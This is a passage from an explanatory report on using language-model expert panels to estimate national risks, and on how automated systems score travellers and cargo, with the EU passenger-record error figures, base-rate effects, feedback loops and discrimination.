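q(*j*, *r*) = M(Q, E, π(*j*), F(*r* − 1))

Here M is the language model, Q the quantity being estimated, E the evidence, π(*j*) the persona, and F(*r* − 1) the summary of the previous round, which is empty in the first round. All five panelists use the same M with different personas, so any error the model learned in training can affect the whole panel, whereas five human experts have at least read different things.

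AI estimates are attractive because they are quick and cheap. Repeating one human workshop with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a single detailed risk model can take human experts up to a month of part-time work. At the AI's speed and price, a government could score several versions of every scenario in its risk register, or repeat a score whenever new evidence arrived.

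### Tests with known answers

To get questions whose answers they could check, Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks that record how often AI agents (language models that can run commands and use tools) succeed at security tasks. One of them, Cybench, lists the success rates of 20 agents on 40 hacking puzzles. The researchers hid one agent's rate, showed a panel the other 19 with a description of each agent, and asked for the missing figure. They repeated this for every agent.

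| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates: GPT-5.1 | Correlation with the true rates: Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise exactly in line with the true values, and 0 means there is no such relationship. Two models with published weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the two in the table. A third, Llama 4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

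These results are strong, but they do not test the Delphi method, because each panel gave a single round of estimates with no mediator or revision. The BountyBench task was also easier than the figure suggests. The benchmark covers finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws, and agents fix flaws far more often than they find them. Guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

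The researchers then withheld the names of the agents and the benchmarks, leaving only numbers. The correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the scores shown can produce negative correlations, because removing a high score from a list lowers the average of the rest, so the guess tends to be low when the true score is high. Without names, the panels had little information except such patterns.

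Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement, while describing the benchmark alone made little difference. The panels evidently used what the model had learned about which AI systems are stronger. Recall of published scores alone does not explain the accuracy, because the errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked for each Cybench score without supplying any other results. The estimates were also nearly as accurate for agents whose results came out after the model's training data ended.

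By contrast, a department scoring a cyber attack on the water supply does not have 19 similar attacks with known results, and the model has not read thousands of comparisons between such attacks. The closest national equivalent to the benchmark test might be a winter flood in a river basin with a long record, where ordinary statistics already work fairly well.

The panels were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. If the ranges appeared as uncertainty lines on the British register's chart, a planner would probably expect them to contain the true value more often.

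### Comparisons with human panels

Where no true answer exists, Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human ones. The simplest comparison used a workshop run by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) and reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a paper from the research organisation SaferAI. Experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance without such help. They then saw five Cybench puzzles of increasing difficulty and assumed, for each one, that it was the hardest the criminals' model could solve.

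The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, and then revised it. Only seven of the twenty people invited answered every question, and the researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who misunderstood what they were estimating.

GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by an average of 5 percentage points. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from the second group's by at least 11.6 points on average. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher, differing from the first group's by an average of 12.8 points, but they also linked harder puzzles to greater danger.

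The models' and human experts' estimates differed most on a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team 123 minutes. The experts gave estimates of 30% to 39%, noting that this time exaggerated the puzzle's technical difficulty. The model panels gave 51% to 61%, perhaps because they treated the time as an accurate measure of that difficulty.

A larger study by Steve Barrett and colleagues, also from SaferAI, asked nine experts about ten quantities in a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Lorenz and Fritz found that the model panels followed the human medians well on probabilities but not on open-ended counts. These are the final medians for the most capable AI assistance:

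| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough total of 12,000 attempts on the human figures, 8,400 on GPT-5.1's and 157,500 on Opus 4.1's. If the other terms in the risk formula stay the same, Opus's figure implies about 13 times as much damage as the humans', which is more than one tenfold step on the British economic scale. The written reasons explain little of the difference. Both model panels listed much the same limits on criminals, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but disagreed about how much growth those limits would allow.

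The third comparison used a 2019 expert study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues on how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2300. Under strong warming, the experts' median for 2050 was 120 millimetres, and both models gave about 65. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's. The study could have been in the models' training data, so even the agreement here is weak evidence.

Lorenz and Fritz also gave GPT-5.1 recent observations that the original panel had not seen. Its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%, including from 1,178 to 941 millimetres for 2300 under strong warming. Yet the new data covered only a few years, and each ice sheet had stayed within a fraction of a millimetre of its earlier trend. The test shows that a panel can respond to new evidence, but not that it responds by the right amount, and Lorenz and Fritz make no claim about that.

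Across the three studies, the models agreed with humans on most quantities and differed most where humans were least certain. A panel of models is therefore more useful for questions close to known cases than for a new kind of catastrophe. Officials can also look for signs that an estimate is unreliable without knowing the true answer, for instance by checking whether two different models disagree.

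The choice of model affects the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates differed on average by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, these gaps shrank to 0.5 and 4.4 points. In the malware comparison, replacing the five specialists with five copies of a general "superforecaster" changed the panel's average by only 2 to 3 points. The final round can therefore look like a consensus among five experts even though it is closer to a single model's opinion.

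### The ransom question

One question in the ransomware study asked about the average ransom, which could be read as the average among victims who paid or among all victims. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five panelists on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims.

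GPT-5.1's written reasons included this calculation, so a reader could find the cause of the gap. Opus 4.1's written reasons mentioned only things like modest increases. The multiplication appeared in its reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer, but these may not show how it reached the figure either. An official with only Opus's written reasons would probably not have found the problem.

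The Delphi procedure then made the Opus panel's results worse. One panelist had started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert was much higher than the rest, that panelist cut its estimate to $275,000 because it was an outlier. On the GPT-5.1 panel, the panelist in the same position kept its estimate, with the explanation that the others had probably mixed the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. Unless someone read that explanation, averaging the estimates would have hidden it too.

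When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every panelist's first estimate for the least capable AI assistance came within 6% of $550,000. Human panels also misread questions, as two experts did in the malware workshop, but reconvening them to answer a corrected version is slow and expensive. This is a good reason to test a question on a model before sending it to experts. Testing would be useful for the British register, where "loss of drinking water", for example, might mean no water at all or water that people have to boil.

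### When five models scored lower than the experts

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) report a less favourable comparison in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*. They invented a medium-sized technology company that supplies services to another firm, and wrote its answers to 18 security questions, such as whether it keeps backups and tests its defences. Fifty volunteers who worked in security or information technology, nearly two-thirds of them at senior or expert level, rated the risk indicated by each answer from 0 to 10. Five language models each did the same five times.

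The models gave an average rating of 1.94, compared with 3.60 for the humans. Their average was lower on every question, but the two groups' ratings tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.81. Both groups gave their highest score to the company's software inventory, which covered only 85% of its programs.

A difference of 1.66 points matters if a score triggers action. If a firm investigated anything rated 3 or higher, the humans' averages would lead it to investigate 17 of the 18 answers, and the models' averages only three. A tool can therefore rank risks much as experts do and still score most of them too low to trigger an investigation.

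Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but their data can't show this because the company is imaginary and has no true level of risk. The humans may have been too cautious, or the two groups may have used the scale differently, since it defined only its ends, as low and high risk. The humans also disagreed among themselves, and the standard deviation of their ratings, 2.44, was larger than the gap between the humans and the models. One plausible explanation for the gap is that people who have dealt with suppliers discount what suppliers say about their own security, while the models took the answers more literally.

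Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans in the malware study and lower ones in the supplier study, where it averaged 1.73. A government therefore cannot correct such a model by adding a point or two to every estimate. One difference is that the malware question asked for a probability and supplied a starting figure of 25%, while the supplier questions asked for a number on a vague scale. The British scales tie each level to stated numbers of deaths or pounds, which should reduce this problem for impacts that can be counted.

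### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a stricter test because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast public events, reported that humans were still ahead of AI systems. It projected that AI could outperform its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027.

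AI systems soon caught up with human forecasters on several measures. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The best systems combine several companies' models, which research different parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can give a system only the information available on a past date and see how different instructions would have changed its forecast.

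Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is cautious about these results, although its author is a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. Parity in July meant that the difference between AI and skilled humans was not statistically significant, and the tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. But the author, who a year earlier thought that language models could not compete with the best humans, now thinks they are close, mainly because a model can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents.

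These results make it reasonable to use AI for the parts of a national assessment that resemble tournament questions, such as whether a named conflict will spread within six months. But the Cup's questions cover many subjects, so a high ranking does not measure geopolitical skill alone. The questions also resolve within months, while the British register covers events over the next two or five years that mostly do not happen.

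Errors in estimates of rare events are hard to detect. Suppose a tool gives each of 40 unrelated risks a 1% chance over five years, when the true chance of each is 5%. The estimates are too low by a factor of five, the width of a likelihood band. There is still about a one-in-eight chance that none of the 40 events occurs, which would make the tool look accurate.

Conflict forecasting is one of the few areas where researchers can check estimates of harm as well as likelihood. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, uses statistical and machine-learning models to forecast deaths in armed conflict. For its 2023/24 prediction challenge, Håvard Hegre and colleagues invited outside teams to forecast monthly deaths in each country and in much smaller grid squares. The teams had to give a probability for every possible death toll instead of a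 single number. A single forecast of 50 deaths could mean either a steady low-level war or a 95% chance of peace and a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths, and a government would prepare for these differently.

The main scoring rule in the challenge rewards teams for placing most of the probability close to the actual death toll and penalises them for being confidently wrong. The organisers also compared every entry with simple benchmarks based on recent deaths in the same place. These benchmarks are hard to beat because most countries have no conflict deaths in most months. A national register could use both methods, forecasting the full range of outcomes and comparing the result with a simple forecast, for any hazard that occurs often enough to be counted.

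### Consequences that nobody observes

An AI system that forecasts events well may not estimate their consequences well. Consequence estimates are conditional, such as how many people would die if attackers released destructive malware in a water company's systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog's author consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters on such questions. Most of the conditions in a national risk register never occur, so most of the estimates can't be checked against outcomes.

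Even when an emergency happens, it gives officials only one result to compare with the estimate. If an attack on the water supply killed 12 people, that would not refute a reasonable worst-case estimate of up to 200 deaths, because the attack might have been mild. Officials would need to see many similar attacks to find out whether the estimate was too high.

Some dimensions also lack a natural unit. Researchers can count deaths, but a score for public outrage or damage to the international order depends on what people choose to include. The weight given to each dimension is a political choice, so a model cannot calculate the correct one.

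Researchers have therefore looked for tests that do not need the true answer. Lorenz and Fritz require an estimator to be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates to move in the right direction when it receives relevant evidence. Murray and colleagues, in their methodology paper, ran further checks on simulated cyber experts. As expected, the estimates rose with an attacker's skill and fell when the defences improved. The researchers also described the same AI systems to the simulated experts using results from two different benchmarks, and the two sets of estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

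A tool must pass such tests, but passing them does not show that its estimates are accurate. A tool that overstated every death toll tenfold would still give higher figures for stronger attackers and lower ones for better defences, and its answers would be perfectly consistent. Agreement between models is not much better evidence, because their developers train them on overlapping text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 models to a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Adding more models could not show that the 10% in the title is right, because the question has no observable answer and the models may have learned from what people had already written about it.

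*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) records similar doubts from a workshop of 22 experts, which dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse of AI. Some participants worried about the lack of evidence that simulated experts are valid, but there was also a strong wish to test them because suitable humans are scarce and expensive. The paper adds that a model's estimates reflect its training data, and that it is circular to use AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are. This circularity could affect entries on cyber attacks or on AI itself, though not a flood score. Several of the paper's contributors helped develop SaferAI's simulated experts, so these doubts do not come from hostility to the idea.

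Workshop participants also raised the political difficulty that policymakers may trust a human panel more than an equally accurate model, because human experts have institutional authority that software lacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining model estimates with human oversight, which would give officials someone to question about a surprising figure.

The most practical proposal from the workshop is to check parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. One way is to run trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and compare the results with the figure in the model. A government could check estimates of consequences in the same way. It can't observe the death toll of a water attack that has not happened, but it could test an AI tool's estimates against records of how long companies took to repair failed pumping stations, how quickly they delivered bottled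 water, and how many people fell ill after past contamination. If the tool is badly wrong about those, the government should not use it to estimate the death toll.

The models in the two comparison studies are no longer new. Lorenz and Fritz compared GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 with human panels. They also used GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, but not in those comparisons. Pinto and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. The forecasting tournaments include newer systems, and the existential-risk study drew its models from a commercial catalogue in November 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated either comparison with the latest models and published the results, although running the ransomware study on GPT-5.1 took eleven minutes and cost $11.

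## How do automated systems score travellers and cargo, and how often are they wrong?

Computers were scoring travellers and cargo long before people used language models to estimate the odds of a pandemic, and officials use the scores to decide whom to question and what to open. The best public figures on the systems' mistakes come from the European Union, where staff rejected the automated flags on more than four in five of the passengers picked out in 2018 and 2019. There seem to be no public figures on how many of the remaining passengers had done anything wrong, or on how many criminals the checks missed.

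### From a booking to a search

Case scoring usually begins with data that a company collected for its own purposes. When a traveller books a flight, the airline's reservation system creates a passenger name record (PNR), which can include the itinerary, payment method, contact details and baggage. One or two days before a flight into or out of the EU departs, the airline sends this record to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit. The unit's computer compares the record with police databases and with travel patterns that analysts consider suspicious. If it finds a match, a staff member reviews the match and either discards it or passes it to an authority such as the police or customs, whose officers decide whether to stop the passenger.

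A match of this kind is a score with only two values. Other systems add up points and refer every case above a threshold to an officer. In the earlier customs example, officers open any container that scores above 60. A container with an odd route (20 points) and a weight mismatch (40) scores exactly 60, so it goes through. A threshold of 50 would stop it, along with every harmless container that has the same two features. Staffing also limits how low the threshold can go, because a port that can open 200 containers a day gains little from a list of 2,000.

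Mistakes can enter the data before any scoring. When the European Commission (2020) reviewed the EU's passenger-record scheme, national authorities reported misspelt names, email addresses in the field for payment details, and surnames with "Mr" attached. Airlines have no duty to check what passengers tell them. Travel agents and tour operators, who handle up to half of all bookings in some countries, often give the airline little more than a name, so a rule about suspicious payment methods cannot be applied to those bookings.

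### Written rules and learned weights

In some systems analysts write the rules, and in others a program learns the weights from past cases. National authorities gave the Commission examples of written rules. One flags passengers who booked through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use. Others flag a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, or luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. An analyst can introduce such a rule as soon as the police learn of a new method, even if they have caught only one smuggler using it, but can keep the rule for years after smugglers have stopped using the method.

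A trained model can weigh hundreds of factors and find combinations that no analyst noticed. Training it requires many past cases with known outcomes, and for cargo these come mostly from inspections. The model therefore learns how often officers found contraband in the containers of a given kind that they chose to open. This may be quite different from how often all containers of that kind hold contraband.

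Suppose a port handles 100,000 containers a year. Officers open the 2,000 that look most suspicious and find drugs in 100. Another 980 containers, 1% of those left unopened, hold drugs that go undetected. If the developer labels every unopened container as clean, the training data include 980 drug shipments labelled "clean" and only 100 labelled "drugs". The model learns mainly to imitate the officers' earlier choices. If the developer leaves out the unopened containers, the labels are more accurate, but the model learns only from containers that already looked suspicious. It has little basis for scoring containers from a well-known company that officers never open, and smugglers have a strong incentive to use such a company.

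Terrorism is harder still because there are so few past cases to learn from. Analysts can instead write rules based on intelligence. Developers can also build models that flag unusual travellers, but nearly all of those travellers are harmless.

The clearest official example of learned weights is the "Hurricane Score", which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) calculates for people whose cases it manages but whom it does not detain. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* explains that the score uses patterns from earlier cases to estimate how likely a person is to abscond. ICE supervises people with high scores more intensively. It has more complete data on outcomes than a port does, because it can normally tell whether someone has disappeared, whereas nobody knows what was in an unopened container. But closer supervision may itself stop people from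 absconding, so a correct high score could look like a mistake in the data for the next version of the model.

### The Automated Targeting System

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), scores both travellers and cargo with its Automated Targeting System. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes the system as a "decision support tool" that compares information about travellers, cargo and vehicles with law-enforcement and intelligence data, using "risk-based scenarios". A scenario here is a pattern that might indicate a smuggler or an attacker. The department's earlier *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Targeting System* (2012) describes the system in almost the same words.

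IT Law Wiki's *Automated Targeting System*, which draws on DHS documents from 2006, describes many rules that capture how legitimate businesses behave, so that unusual behaviour stands out. Analysts constantly revised them to meet new threats. Machine learning now also plays some part. Just Security reports that a CBP tool called Passenger Targeting and Vetting uses AI to analyse travel patterns and historical records, picks out passengers for extra scrutiny, and feeds its results into the Automated Targeting System.

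The public does not know which factors this tool uses, how it weights them, or whether it learned those weights from past inspections. In an inventory of its AI systems, DHS disclosed only that CBP had tested the tool and dealt with its risks, and that the details might be too sensitive to release. In a notice under the *Privacy Act of 1974*, DHS has also moved to exempt the Automated Targeting System's records from parts of that law, which lets people see what the government holds on them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for documents about a related program that gives travellers risk scores. In 2016 one of its lawyers complained, in EPIC's *Automated Targeting System*, that travellers could not see how officials produced the scores, and said they needed a chance to correct errors. There seem to be no published error rates for the Automated Targeting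 System comparable with the European figures.

### European passenger records

More is public about the EU scheme. A 2016 directive requires each member country to run a Passenger Information Unit, which may make two kinds of automated comparison. It can look for known people, for example by checking names against lists of wanted suspects. It can also apply "pre-determined criteria", combinations of risk indicators meant to find criminals the police do not yet know about.

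Units develop the criteria from historical records and test new ones on old data before using them. In one case from the Commission's review, analysts wrote criteria after several drug smugglers were arrested. The criteria later flagged a passenger unknown to the police, and officers found 4 kilograms of heroin. In another case, criteria flagged a traveller who might have been heading for a terrorist training camp and later proved to belong to a violent extremist organisation.

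In the Commission's account, analysts choose the indicators. The EU's highest court has since barred self-learning AI from the scheme, as EU Reporter noted. The criteria remain secret, apart from examples like those above. In many countries, the unit's data protection officer helps develop and review them.

### The screening rules of ETIAS

The EU plans a similar approach for visitors who do not need a visa. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require them to apply online before travelling to any of 30 European countries. austria.info's *ETIAS* lists what they must declare, including their education, occupation, criminal convictions and past travel to conflict zones.

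Besides checking applicants against databases, ETIAS will apply "screening rules". The 2018 regulation that created the system defines these as an algorithm that profiles applicants by comparing their data with risk indicators. An indicator can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A hypothetical indicator might pick out men aged 20 to 30 from a particular city who have no occupation. If an applicant matches an indicator, staff examine the application by hand, and it is not automatically refused.

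Under the regulation, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets the indicators, so the screening rules are closer to an analyst's list than a trained model. The categories of data are public, but the EU has not published which combinations will count as risky.

Nobody can measure ETIAS's errors yet because the system is not running. The EU missed its late-2026 launch target, and in early December Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Reise-App* described ETIAS as not yet introduced. The official website gives no launch date. According to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, the Czech and Polish embassies in Canada expect a launch in 2027, and a Polish newspaper reports that Poland is planning for April to June.

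### Why an accurate tool can be wrong about almost everyone it flags

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common what the tool is looking for is in the screened population. Suppose 100 million people travel in a year, 100 of them are real threats, and a tool flags 99% of the threats and 1% of everyone else. That is far more accurate than public evidence suggests any real tool is. The tool would flag 99 threats, but it would also flag 999,999 harmless people (false positives), so only about one flag in 10,000 would be right.

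In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of threats that the tool flags, and *f* the share of harmless people that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same tool gives very different results when it looks for something more common.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
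| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |

A tool that works well for catching cigarette smugglers may therefore be nearly useless for identifying terrorists, even if it distinguishes both from ordinary travellers equally well. A seller could truthfully call it "99% accurate" in either case. An officer who hears that figure may well assume a flagged traveller is 99% likely to be a threat, when the real chance could be 0.01%.

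For rare threats, reducing false positives matters much more than catching the last few offenders. Raising the share of threats caught from 99% to 100% finds one more person, while halving the false positive rate spares half a million travellers. That would still leave half a million wrongly flagged. For half of the flags to be right, the tool could flag only about one harmless traveller in a million.

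### What the European error figures mean

The Commission published the share of passengers that automated checks flagged and the share that staff then passed to the authorities. Its percentages convert to the following numbers per million passengers.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the computer | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after human review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Share of flags that staff rejected | 84% | 81% |

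On the 2019 figures, the computer would flag about one passenger on every full 200-seat plane, and staff would pass on about one passenger for every four or five planes. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), put the share of incorrect matches in both years at "at least five out of six", or 83%. The Commission's percentages give a slightly lower share for 2019.

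The result is much better than one in 10,000, for a few likely reasons. The units look for drug traffickers, fugitives and other serious criminals, who are much more common than terrorists. A match with a wanted person's name and date of birth is also stronger evidence than an odd itinerary. And staff can refer a case for a closer look without showing that the passenger has committed a crime.

The published rejection rate combines name matches with matches to suspicious patterns, so it does not show how well the patterns work. Many rejected matches may be passengers who share a name with a wanted person. Some rejected matches may also have been correct. One country told the Commission that its staff had to discard a large majority of matches because the records lacked the details, such as a date of birth, that they needed to confirm who the passenger was.

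Much less is known about the passengers whom staff passed on to the police and other authorities. In some countries, these authorities told the units little about what happened next, citing confidentiality, data protection and open investigations. In one country, the authorities believed they had no legal basis for giving feedback on individual cases. Fewer than 2% of the computer's flags would have been right if one in ten of the passengers passed on in 2019 had committed a serious crime, and about 9% if half had. The Commission acknowledged that countries' statistics were not fully standardised and could not support hard quantitative analysis.

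Campaigners and judges drew opposite conclusions from the rejection rate. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that five wrong matches out of six should be ample evidence that the method is unsuitable. The Court accepted that the errors limited the system's usefulness, but noted that the system had already identified some dangerous passengers. It held that the system's suitability depended essentially on whether the human check worked properly. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, noted that the Court did not say how many false positives would be too many.

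The rejection rate cannot settle this dispute because its importance depends on what happens to the people whose matches are rejected. If an employee discards a match a day before the flight, the passenger may never know, although a stranger has looked through their travel details. Being held for questioning is much worse. A high rejection rate before anyone is stopped could even mean that the reviewers are doing their job. It would be more useful to know how many innocent people officers stopped, for how long, and how often they stopped the same people again.

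### Do flags work better than random checks?

Border agencies reply that a flag only helps officers decide where to look and is not an accusation. They cannot question every traveller, so the fair comparison is with another way of choosing whom to question, such as random selection. The Commission argued similarly, citing the small share of passengers passed to the authorities as evidence that the system spares most innocent travellers.

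In the example with 100 million travellers, the agencies would be right. Random checks would find about one threat per million travellers, while checks of flagged travellers would find about one per 10,000, so officers would find about 99 times as many threats with the same number of checks. The tool would be far better than chance, even though almost everyone it flagged would be harmless. But the example assumes that the tool catches 99% of threats, and no agency has shown that a real tool comes close to that rate.

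A customs agency could test its system by opening some containers at random. Suppose a port opens its 2,000 highest-scoring containers and another 2,000 chosen by lottery from all arrivals. If officers find drugs in 100 of the high-scoring containers and 20 of the random ones, selecting by score finds drugs at five times the rate of random selection. The random sample also suggests that about 1% of all containers hold drugs, which helps the port estimate how much it misses. If officers find drugs in only 25 of the high-scoring containers, the score is little better than random selection.

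Random selection is a low standard, so the agency should also compare the score with experienced officers' choices and with a short list of simple rules. For each inspection, it would need to record why staff chose the container, how thoroughly they searched it and what they found, including when they found nothing. But officers would spend time searching containers, most of which would be harmless, and delay the companies waiting for them.

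This test does not work for terrorism, because a random sample of a million travellers would contain, on average, one threat. Agencies can send covert testers through the system with suspicious bookings, but this only measures whether the system detects the patterns the testers thought of. They can also check whether the rules would have flagged past attackers, provided analysts did not write the rules with those attackers in mind.

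The Commission relied largely on the number of matches, successful cases and the views of national authorities. Some of the cases are impressive, but the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, objected that there were few of them compared with the mass of passenger data that the units process. Successful cases also do not show whether officers would have found the same people by other means. On this point, the Commission argued in its review that the effect of passenger data is often impossible to isolate because they are usually one tool among several. That is reasonable for a two-year investigation of a trafficking network, but less convincing for an airport search, where an officer can write down what prompted the search and whether it found anything.

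### Feedback loops

Using old arrests to decide whom to check next is sensible, and it led to the 4 kilograms of heroin. It can also create a feedback loop, in which the people a system flags now affect the data it uses to flag others later.

Suppose two air routes carry 10,000 passengers each, and 1% of the passengers on each route are carrying drugs. Officers happen to check 800 people on the northern route and catch eight smugglers, and they check 200 on the southern route and catch two. An analyst who counts only arrests would conclude that the northern route is four times as dangerous. If the agency divides next year's checks in proportion to arrests, it will again check 800 and 200 people, and the mistake will persist. If it shifts even more checks to the northern route, with 950 there and 50 on the southern route, the northern route will on average produce 19 times as many arrests,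 although the two are still equally risky.

A system could avoid this loop by learning from arrests per check. Officers caught 1% of the people they checked on each route, so the system would treat the routes alike. But officers choose whom to check, and if they choose more carefully in the north, the rates will differ even when smuggling is equally common on both routes. Once officers stop checking the southern route entirely, nobody can tell how risky it is. A few random checks on every route would keep providing that information.

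Smugglers make this worse because they respond to the checks. They would eventually notice that the southern route was checked less and move there, while the system kept learning about the northern one. The Commission noted that analysts need to detect such changes quickly. Police have also warned that closer screening of flights may push criminals towards trains, buses and ferries, where most countries collect no comparable data.

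ETIAS could also develop a feedback loop. The 2018 regulation allows the central unit to base its indicators partly on statistics showing an abnormally high refusal rate for a particular group of applicants. Such an indicator would send more of the group's applications to staff for examination, and closer examination could turn up more reasons to refuse. To detect this, the EU could have staff examine a random sample of applications that matched no indicator and compare how often they would refuse those with how often they refuse applications that did match.

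### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

Applying the same scoring method to everyone does not guarantee equal treatment. According to IT Law Wiki, the Automated Targeting System does this "to preclude any possibility of disparate treatment". But suppose a rule flags anyone who pays cash for a last-minute ticket. In one community of 10,000 innocent travellers, 5% buy tickets this way, perhaps because many have no credit card. In another of the same size, 1% do. The rule flags 500 innocent people in the first and 100 in the second.

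Name matching has a similar effect. The Commission found that without a date of birth it may be impossible to confirm the identity of passengers with common names. A person who shares a name with a wanted suspect may therefore match repeatedly, while someone with a rare name never does. Adding a date of birth would remove many of these errors but would mean collecting more personal data about everyone.

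EU law forbids criteria based on race, religion, political opinions and other sensitive characteristics, although four countries had not written this ban correctly into national law when the Commission reviewed the scheme. National authorities told the Commission that their software filters out such data, so criteria cannot be based on them. Indirect discrimination is still possible, because a route, a travel agency or a surname may indicate a person's origins. The Court found that passenger data, taken as a whole, may also reveal dietary habits or state of health.

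The legal paper *The grand gala of PNR litigations* also warns that automated screening can compound discrimination because it turns assumptions about personal characteristics and risk into code. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* examines how the Court treats discrimination in both the automated stage and the manual review. A reviewer who shares a rule's assumptions would be unlikely to correct its errors.

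Even a carefully built score cannot treat two groups equally in every respect if their base rates differ. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 travellers, with 200 smugglers in group A and 50 in group B. In each group, a tool catches 80% of the smugglers, and one in five of the travellers it flags is a smuggler.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers flagged | 800 | 200 |
| Smugglers caught | 160 | 40 |
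| Innocent travellers flagged | 640 of 9,800 (6.5%) | 160 of 9,950 (1.6%) |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be smugglers, but an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged. The agency could raise the threshold for group A until innocent people in both groups faced the same risk. It would then miss more smugglers in group A, and flagged people in the two groups would no longer be equally likely to be smugglers. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. The figures of 200 and 50 may also be wrong, since they would usually come from past inspections. Officers may have found more smugglers in group A because they searched it more often.

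Agencies that delete data on ethnicity to prevent discrimination also make these error rates harder to measure. One solution is a separate study in which researchers, but not border officers, can link scores to such data.

Just Security reports that Eric Hysen, then chief AI officer at DHS, found that ICE was not testing the output of the Hurricane Score algorithm enough for bias. His team ran more tests and concluded that the score showed no demographic bias. How reassuring that is depends on whether the team compared, for each group, how often people with high scores absconded or how often people who would not have absconded received high scores.

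## Why does it matter if nobody can see how a tool weighs its evidence?

An error rate measures how often a scoring tool is wrong, but a traveller cannot learn from it why the tool flagged her, and an official cannot use it to defend the flag. Two tools with the same error rate can flag completely different people because they weigh the same facts differently. An agency that cannot see those weights will struggle to check whether a high score came from good evidence or from a stand-in for ethnicity.

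### Three sources of opacity

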